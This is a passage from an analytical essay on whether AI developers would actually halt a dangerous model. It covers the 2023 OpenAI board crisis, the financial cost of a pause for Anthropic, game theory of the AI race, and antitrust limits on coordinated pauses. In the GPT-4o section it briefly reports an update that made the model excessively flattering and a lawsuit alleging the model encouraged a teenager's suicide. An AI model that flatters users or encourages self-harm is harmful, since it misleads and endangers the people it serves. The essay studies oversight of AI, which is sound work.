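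Sutskever's behaviour fits the financial explanation less well. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them. That implies Sutskever's shares were worth about $4 billion, yet he voted for the dismissal. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity and that he changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". A witness may prefer to give that explanation rather than a selfish one. Sutskever also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he may not have realised when he voted that his shares were at risk.

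The resignations on Friday night are the best evidence of loyalty, because Brockman, Pachocki and the others left before Microsoft had offered anyone compensation. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had pledged loyalty to Altman and Brockman and told them they would resign. His account is second-hand, and his company was trying to secure the same people, but the early resignations support it.

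Fear that OpenAI would collapse affected people with different interests. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to go to Microsoft's competitors, and that hiring them himself was "definitely not my preferred thing". He was also trying to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. OpenAI's executives cited the risk of collapse when they argued for reinstating Altman, and this argument persuaded Sutskever.

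The board gave employees almost nothing to weigh against all this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the dismissal, and he suspected that jealousy might have played a part. If he could not get an explanation from the directors, ordinary employees had little chance of finding one. Murati could have helped, because her evidence filled Sutskever's memo. But Toner testified that Murati did not want to tell her team what part she had played, and that she was waiting to see how things would turn out without realizing that she could influence the outcome herself.

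Nobody can say how much each motive contributed. Most of the testimony comes from directors and executives, and an employee's signature on the letter does not show whether that person was concerned about shares, Altman or having a job.

### Did investors and staff overrule the board?

Second Thoughts concludes from the crisis that a board's authority lasts only as long as investors and employees agree with it, and expects similar pressure on anyone who tries to shut down a profitable AI system. The people with the power to stop the system usually belong to the organisation that built it. The owners and customers who would lose money are easy to identify, while the benefit of a shutdown, a lower chance of some uncertain disaster, is spread across everyone. Microsoft had no formal role in choosing OpenAI's new directors, but GeekWire describes its part as "closer to a shadow veto".

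The outcome mostly supports this reading, except that the old board won concessions in return for giving way. D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an investigation into the events that had led to his dismissal. The new directors hired an outside law firm to carry it out. The old directors' legal authority was too weak to keep Altman out, but it gave them bargaining power because only they could reinstate him and appoint their successors.

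### Was the dismissal about safety?

On another reading, the crisis was a dispute over management and has little relevance to an emergency stop. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Second Thoughts quotes, interviewed people on both sides and concluded that it was "a pure fight over control". In his view, the directors believed they could not govern Altman, and had no particular objection to a product or to the speed of development. Toner gave a similar account under oath, describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight rather than a single cause.

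The essay also repeats a rumour that Sutskever turned against Altman because OpenAI had moved chips from safety research to commercial work. In court, Sutskever gave another reason, saying that executives who lack correct information cannot "reach any grand goal".

No director justified the dismissal by pointing to a dangerous system. In that sense the board was not attempting a safety halt, and its failure does not show that employees would resist one. Still, the dispute is hard to separate completely from safety. Three of the six items on McCauley's list concern safety reviews that Altman had allegedly bypassed or misreported, and another concerns the missing safety expert. Each time, the directors objected more to the information they had received, or had failed to receive, than to the model itself. The evidence for these objections also had gaps, since Sutskever testified that he did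 not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review.

A board needs reliable information before it can order a halt. Applying Perez's test for a stop rule means asking whose knowledge counts in judging the danger, and OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of theirs. They could not have stopped the release of ChatGPT, because they did not know it was about to happen.

### Would better preparation have changed the result?

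Perhaps the board simply handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever, who took part, called the process "rushed" and blamed his colleagues' inexperience. At trial he added that they had relied on poor legal advice. Nadella called it "amateur city". Sutskever also avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff, according to *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Babu, Sophia and colleagues, 2026).

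The directors could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo and given employees a reason backed by evidence. They could also have made sure that the interim chief executive supported the decision and would defend it in public, and considered beforehand where the staff might go.

Most of these steps would have meant telling more people. The decision needed all four directors' votes, and Second Thoughts suggests that the other three hurried because they feared Sutskever might change his mind. He did change it within days, so the fear was reasonable. Secrecy helped them pass the decision but left them with hardly any allies when they had to defend it. Directors with a larger majority could have prepared more openly, so the deadlock over new members mattered more than it may have seemed at the time.

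A reader commenting beneath the essay argues that its author has the lesson backwards. The reader says people supported the board while they assumed that Altman had done something seriously wrong, and turned against it when no such reason appeared. That may well be true of many who signed the letter on Monday, but it does not explain why colleagues resigned on Friday night, before the board had had much time to explain itself. A good explanation would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but it is impossible to know whether it would have reduced them enough, and Microsoft could have made the same offer either way.

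### What carries over to a safety halt

Employees would find a halt easier to accept than Altman's dismissal. A company can pause a training run or postpone a release without removing a popular leader, and everyone keeps their job and shares. The board would also, one hopes, have evidence about a particular model that the company's engineers could examine, and some of those engineers might have been the first to report the problem. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if managers and staff agreed that a halt was necessary.

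The crisis is much more relevant to a halt that the chief executive opposes. If a board orders a release postponed and the chief executive refuses, or agrees and then delays, the board can repeat the order, but its main remaining option is to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors tried to do. Because that attempt failed, a chief executive has less reason to obey the first order. OpenAI's later Safety and Security Committee can require a halt to a release without dismissing anyone, but it also depends on managers and staff to carry out its decision.

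The case also shows that a board's order may not shut down every copy of a model. If OpenAI's directors had ordered the company to switch off GPT-4 in 2023, Microsoft's own GPT-4 service would still have been running, and someone would have had to persuade or compel Microsoft to shut it down too.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. A rival repeating Microsoft's offer would probably need far more than $25 billion to replace employees' shares, so a mass departure might be harder to finance. Employees would also lose much more if a halt lowered the company's value, even if none of them intended to leave.

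## What does a developer lose by stopping?

OpenAI's employees had shares to protect in 2023, and a company that orders a halt also has money at stake. It could lose sales during the halt, customers who leave for good, and revenue from a new model that arrives late. Stopping won't recover money already spent and rarely cancels bills the company has agreed to pay. Anthropic's filings from the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public, allow rough estimates of the lost income.

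### Money already spent

Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a training run and needs another $100 million to finish it when its safety team finds a reason to stop. The $900 million is what economists call a sunk cost, because no decision can recover it. The executives should therefore weigh what the finished model would earn against the remaining $100 million and the danger of continuing.

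People often count the sunk cost anyway. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an aviation company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would still spend the rest of the budget to finish their own. Another 60 students were told that the company had spent nothing on the plane, and only 10 of them would spend the same amount on it.

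Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money, in which they randomly charged sixty people buying season tickets at a university theatre either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, the full-price buyers saw 4.11 plays on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half the groups no longer differed reliably, so the effect of paying more had faded within months.

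Personal responsibility seems to strengthen the effect. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a finance executive who gives $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. Some students made that choice themselves, while others read that a predecessor had made it. They then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

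Later researchers did not always find this. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested Staw's idea on marketing decisions and found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 participants. Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, built a computer game in which players paid to reach an island and then chose how long to dig for treasure. The tendency to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach was small and erratic.

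The experiments suggest that past spending can make people continue a project, most clearly when they chose it themselves and the project is hypothetical. Nobody in these experiments ran a company or weighed a danger to the public. Still, the executive who approved a training run must often decide whether to abandon it, and Staw's most committed group was in the same position. Past spending should discourage a temporary pause less than a cancellation, because the company keeps the partly trained model.

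### Revenue that stops and bills that continue

Anthropic would lose most of its income within the hour if it switched its models off, because most of its customers pay for what they use. In 2025, usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and the company expects usage to remain by far the larger source.

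A developer that stops may still have to pay for computing power, its largest expense. Anthropic buys computing power years ahead, under contracts that mostly charge it whether or not it uses the chips. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft of its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports similar terms with Amazon, and The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that Anthropic must pay suppliers even if it abandons a lease.

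Anthropic will owe these future payments whether or not it halts, so they resemble sunk costs in that decision. They still matter because the company needs cash to meet them, and because it can't reduce its losses during a stoppage by cutting them, as most businesses could with their expenses. Anthropic told investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

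### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Press reports gave several totals for these contracts within a few weeks, and the totals differ mainly in their dates and in what they include.

| Total | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft that Reuters saw in September: six partners, over a decade |
| Up to $807 billion | Journalists' tallies of the contracts in the public filing of October 26 |
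| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases as of September 30, in the amended filing of November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | The same kind of total in a later version |

Four items in the September figure total $413.7 billion, which matches the 80% that CNA describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic planned to spend $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft, and owed $161.2 billion on equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. The rest of the figure was up to $84.5 billion for chips from Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice, and over $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD.

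Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so reporters added up the contracts. The agreement with Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, added up to $86 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the newsletter thezvi quotes. Those two changes account for about $122 billion of the $289 billion increase since September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that the $807 billion total includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen.

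The November totals are the best available because they come from Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the latest total and adds that the company has another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without a fixed price. But the 80% share applies to the September contracts and may not hold for the larger sum, since Anthropic can drop the SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

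For a halt of days or weeks, the payments due soon matter more than a total that runs to 2045. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That is $191 million a day, slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Even contracts that can be canceled with 90 days' notice would still have to be paid during a two-week halt.

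### A fourteen-day halt

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion. Over 92 days that is about $184 million a day, so withdrawing every product for 14 days would forgo about $2.6 billion. This rests on several assumptions:

- sales would otherwise have continued at the third quarter's average;
- subscribers get their money back for the missing days;
- customers do not catch up afterwards on work they had to postpone;
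- everyone comes back when service resumes.

The first assumption makes the estimate too low for a growing company, and the third makes it too high. The fourth is the most doubtful.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $10 billion in the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), or $1.5 billion for 14 days. If the company stopped all training and kept selling, the picture would change:

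| | Withdraw every product for 14 days | Pause all training for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the halt | About $2.6 billion | None |
| Fees to sales partners saved | About $0.2 billion | None |
| Bill for computing left idle | About $0.5 billion | Up to about $1.0 billion |
| Losses afterwards | Customers who do not return | New models that arrive later |

The savings assume that Anthropic still pays sales partners the share of revenue it paid them in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of the year went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The split used here for idle computing assumes the same share in the third quarter. That share overstates how much computing a training pause would leave idle, because staff could carry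 on with other research. The bills for idle computing are not a loss on top of the lost sales, because Anthropic would have paid them anyway.

During a training pause, Anthropic could move some of those chips to serving customers, because it runs its computing as one pool for all purposes. It told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so its sales might even rise for a while.

The cost of a pause comes later, through delay. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue had grown by a factor of 1.467 since the previous quarter. If a 14-day pause pushed the whole of that growth back by 14 days, revenue at any later date would be lower by:

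1 − 1.467^(−14/92) ≈ 5.7%

For a quarter the size of the third quarter, that comes to about $1 billion. The shortfall would recur every quarter while the growth continued, so within a year a training pause could cost more than a two-week withdrawal. This estimate is an upper limit, because growth also comes from new customers and extra chips, and a pause early in a project may not delay the release at all.

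Anthropic could afford either halt. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). $2.6 billion is about 2% of that. Its share sale in November raised another $79.4 billion. At its third-quarter rate of spending, the company could survive well over a year with no revenue.

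The larger loss may fall on shareholders. At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to staff. A 1% fall would erase $15 billion, nearly six times the revenue lost in a two-week withdrawal. Investors had already cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion after the company showed them detailed finances, and Yeni Şafak links the cut to slower growth. If a halt made investors doubt future growth, shareholders could lose far more than the company would lose in sales, even if it had plenty of cash.

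### What Anthropic told investors about pausing

Anthropic warned in a filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also wrote that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with companies that do without them.

These warnings are weak evidence of how much the fear of loss affects Anthropic's decisions. Lawyers include almost every possible risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over risks the company didn't disclose. Anthropic listed 88 risks over 93 pages. It also disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve security, so the expected loss did not prevent that delay.

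On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is easy to make while the share price is rising, but he has unusual freedom to keep it because he and the other six founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A less generous view, published in the newsletter thezvi, is that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

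### Customers who depend on a model

The worked example assumed that every customer returns. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. If an average-sized customer among those five left after a withdrawal, Anthropic would lose about $850 million in revenue each quarter. After three quarters, that departure would have cost as much as the two-week withdrawal itself.

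O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that developers would become less willing to withdraw a model once other companies had built it into their products. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, which was the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT for over a year, is a partial test of that prediction.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day without warning. Users protested immediately. Some had built their work routines around the older model, and others described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get it back, and within a week they had it. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake.

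The episode only partly fits the prediction. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its own app but not from the service it sells to developers, so software companies that had built products on the model kept their access throughout. O'Brien and colleagues would expect OpenAI to spare those customers, though a company might do the same out of ordinary commercial courtesy. But individual users forced the reversal, and their dependence was partly emotional.

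OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because it wanted a simpler menu of models and thought the new one was better, not because of safety, so it had little reason to resist the complaints. Its decision to restore the model became harder to defend later that month, when the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. It kept selling access to the model for about five more months, although nobody outside the company can say how much the protests influenced that.

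At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, and it removed the model on February 13. Some users protested again, but this time the company kept to its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates users' attachment, because by then only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people.

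OpenAI succeeded the second time after most people had moved to newer models. A developer that finds a serious danger cannot wait six months for its customers to switch. It would have to act while they depended on the model most, as OpenAI did in August, and keep to its decision despite the same complaints, though it would have a better reason to give them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, days after releasing it, and users did not protest on a similar scale. They got the previous version back the same week, which suggests that withdrawing a model is easier when the developer has an acceptable older one ready.

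### When reluctance is reasonable

Some of the loss falls on people outside the company, so a developer may hesitate for reasons beyond revenue. A business that handles customer calls with a model may have no staff left to answer them, and a programmer may be halfway through a repair the model planned. People who talk to a chatbot every day for companionship can suffer when it disappears overnight, as the reaction to GPT-4o's removal showed.

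A simple comparison shows how much evidence a halt might need. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > D + U

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that a halt would prevent, D is the developer's loss and U is the harm to users. With D at $2.6 billion and U at zero, a 1% chance of danger justifies a two-week withdrawal of every Anthropic product only if the harm would be worth more than $260 billion. At a 10% chance the threshold falls to $26 billion. Any harm to users raises both figures. For a narrow flaw that engineers could fix in a day, leaving the service on may well be the right choice.

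A company weighing its own losses will usually decide against halting more often than this calculation would justify, because it bears nearly all of D, most of H would fall on strangers, and it can lose no more than it owns. Executives also hear about U from customers on the first day of a halt. Harm to users is a sound reason for caution about sudden withdrawals, but it is also a convenient argument for a company with other reasons to keep selling. One way to judge a company's motive is to check whether it has prepared for a stop in ways that protect users, for example by keeping an older model ready or arranging continued service for hospitals. A developer worried mainly about its customers would want those arrangements in place before a halt.

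## How does competition discourage a company from stopping alone?

How much a company loses by halting also depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. If they keep training, they may release better models first and take customers who never come back. A company may therefore be willing to stop only if its rivals stop too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can help explain why.

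### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each is about to train a new model with the same weakness in its safeguards. Each can halt for six months to fix the weakness or carry on. The numbers here are invented:

- The two companies will earn $20 billion between them, and they split it equally if they make the same choice.
- A company that carries on while its rival halts takes $6 billion of the rival's sales.
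- Each model trained with the weakness costs both companies an average of $4 billion, because an accident would bring lawsuits, strict regulation and lost trust for the whole industry.

Their results, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B halts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A carries on | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

The two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather halt together than race, but each makes $2 billion more by carrying on, whatever the other does. If B halts, A gets $12 billion by carrying on and $10 billion by halting. If B carries on, A gets $2 billion by carrying on and nothing by halting. B faces the same payoffs, so both carry on and get $2 billion each.

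The $2 billion is the $6 billion in sales that A gains or protects, minus the $4 billion in damage that A expects to do to itself. The dilemma exists whenever the damage to A from its own model is above zero but less than the sales at stake. Three changes can remove the dilemma.

Greater shared danger could make halting the better choice for company A whatever its rival did. This would be true if each unsafe model cost each company $7 billion. If the rival halted, A would make $10 billion by halting too and $9 billion by carrying on. If the rival carried on, A would lose $3 billion by halting and $4 billion by carrying on. But this calculation counts only damage to the company itself, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside both companies.

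The result changes if a single unsafe model can cause all $7 billion of damage. If B halts, A still does better by halting, which gets it 10 rather than 9. If B carries on, the damage happens whatever A does, and A gets −3 by halting and 3 by carrying on. Each company will then stop only if it expects the other to stop.

If A's lead is so large that a halt would cost it only $1 billion in sales, A gains by halting no matter what B does, because it avoids $4 billion in damage. This incentive weakens as B catches up.

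Suppose A and B agree to halt, each can check on the other, and each will resume as soon as it sees the other cheating. If B takes a fraction f of the six months to notice, A gets roughly 12f + 2(1 − f) billion dollars by cheating. That is more than the $10 billion from keeping the agreement only if f is above 0.8, so even slow checks would deter cheating in this example. They would fail if a few weeks' head start could decide the whole market. An enforceable fine of more than $2 billion would also remove the incentive to cheat.

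*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on sacrificing safety than on skill.

They also found that information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. A team may be more careful when it knows nothing about its rivals, because learning that one is close behind gives it a reason to cut its precautions. Checking that a rival has stopped is useful, but an inspection that also reveals how capable the rival's models are could increase the danger.

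### How company rules allow for rivals

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). In February 2026, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this general pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. The two promises that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

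If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, even if that requires a delay.

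Neither promise covers the situation in the table, where a close rival has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has no duty to delay. It must still publish its reasons for going ahead, and if comparisons with rivals play a major role in them, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

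Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

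Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the revision, points out that the company could always change the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause alone. A promise that a company can withdraw does little to reassure a rival, although the embarrassment of withdrawing it publicly gives the company some reason to keep it.

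The new promise may rarely apply, because Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI takes the opposite starting point. Its safeguards apply by default, but if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI would first have to:

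- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it. One reason for concern is that the least careful company could lower everyone else's standards. OpenAI must stay more protective than such a rival, which limits how far it could lower its own. But the condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it appears, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may seem to add little risk. OpenAI also makes that judgement itself, while it is losing customers to the rival.

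### Could companies agree to stop together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Legal researcher Nicholas Felstead writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

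Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate, and everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Schuett said that a pause would happen only after a failed test and that its length would not be arbitrary. He also thought the lack of reliable tests was probably the main obstacle.

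Competition law is another obstacle, this time to companies agreeing to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A joint promise not to develop or release products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

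Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. AI companies could also face years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whatever federal officials decided.

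The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | What makes a company stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Public pressure | Low |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's test results | Moderate |
| Companies sign an agreement with one another | Their mutual promise | High |
| A statute requires a pause | The law | Largely removed |

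Companies that each decide alone whether to stop run little legal risk, but competition still discourages them from stopping. Binding promises, inspections and penalties would change those incentives, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A statute would change the incentives and remove the legal risk, though Felstead saw no sign that one was imminent. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

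### The calls for a common pace in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. In July employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei adopted the phrase on September 12, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
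2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits.

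Other companies answered quickly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat.

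None of these replies commits a company to slowing down. OpenAI's promise matters most, because evaluators inside both companies could verify compliance with a later agreement. But a company that stays out of such an agreement can keep taking customers from those that slow down, so Meta's position matters even if the others are sincere.

Many critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's wish to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argued that Anthropic could gain an advantage if governments imposed its own restrictions on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* added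 that new companies would struggle to afford compliance.

These objections are good reasons not to let the largest companies write the rules, but they don't show that Amodei is insincere. A company that truly wanted to slow down would also need its rivals to be under the same limits, so it would ask for much the same rules as one that wanted to keep rivals out. Its motives are easier to judge from the sacrifices it makes before anyone else has to, such as Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

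Competition is also only part of Amodei's case against stopping completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he wouldn't, competition is not the main obstacle to such a pause.

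Amodei also argues that competition can encourage caution. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a company would lose fewer sales by stopping if the halt attracted staff or customers. But thezvi replies that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also pushes its competitors to develop AI faster.

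### Would someone else build it anyway?

The usual argument against halting alone is that another company would build the same model. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that people have less reason to avoid causing a harm if they expect others to cause it anyway. In the earlier calculation, a 1% chance of danger justified withdrawing all of Anthropic's products for two weeks if the harm would exceed $260 billion. If a rival had a 90% chance of causing the same harm regardless, the withdrawal would prevent only a tenth of it on average, and the threshold would rise to $2.6 trillion.

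That reasoning applies only to harm that a rival would duplicate. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its own test, whatever Anthropic or Google was doing. Delay can also be valuable even if a rival eventually builds the same thing. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Every company can also make this argument about the others, so it may be true mainly because they all believe it.

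Some people who want AI development to stop argue that a leading developer should close and announce that it can't make its technology safe. Governments might take the warning more seriously from a company that had given up a fortune to deliver it. Rivals that promise to slow down if others do would also have to decide whether to keep that promise. But the company could no longer study or influence the most advanced models, although it could spend its remaining money on safety research using existing ones. The public might also conclude that the company closed because its business had failed.

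Anthropic wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public process needed to decide what should happen next. No leading developer has tested whether closing would persuade others to slow down. Amodei's September essay was a much weaker test, and the results were mixed. OpenAI copied the promise about evaluators within hours, but President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to win the race. Closing would be far more convincing than an essay, but a company could do it only once and would have little influence left if governments ignored it.

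Competition is a serious reason to hesitate over a permanent closure, because the company would give up its position for a policy change that may not happen. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a short halt over a specific fault, because the company can resume once the fault is fixed, and its own model can't cause an accident in the meantime.

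## Who is blamed for a needless halt, and who for a missed one?

A short halt over a specific fault may do a company little harm, but colleagues can still blame the manager who ordered it if the fault turns out to be trivial. If the manager lets the work continue and something goes wrong, the manager shares the blame with the many others who also let it continue. A manager who worries about blame may therefore let work continue when stopping it would be better for everyone.

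### How sure should someone be before halting?

Let p be the probability that a danger is real. A needless halt costs C, and a missed halt costs H.

Halting is a mistake only if the danger is not real, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C. Carrying on is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × H. Halting is the better choice when

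p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, and dividing by C + H gives

p > C / (C + H)

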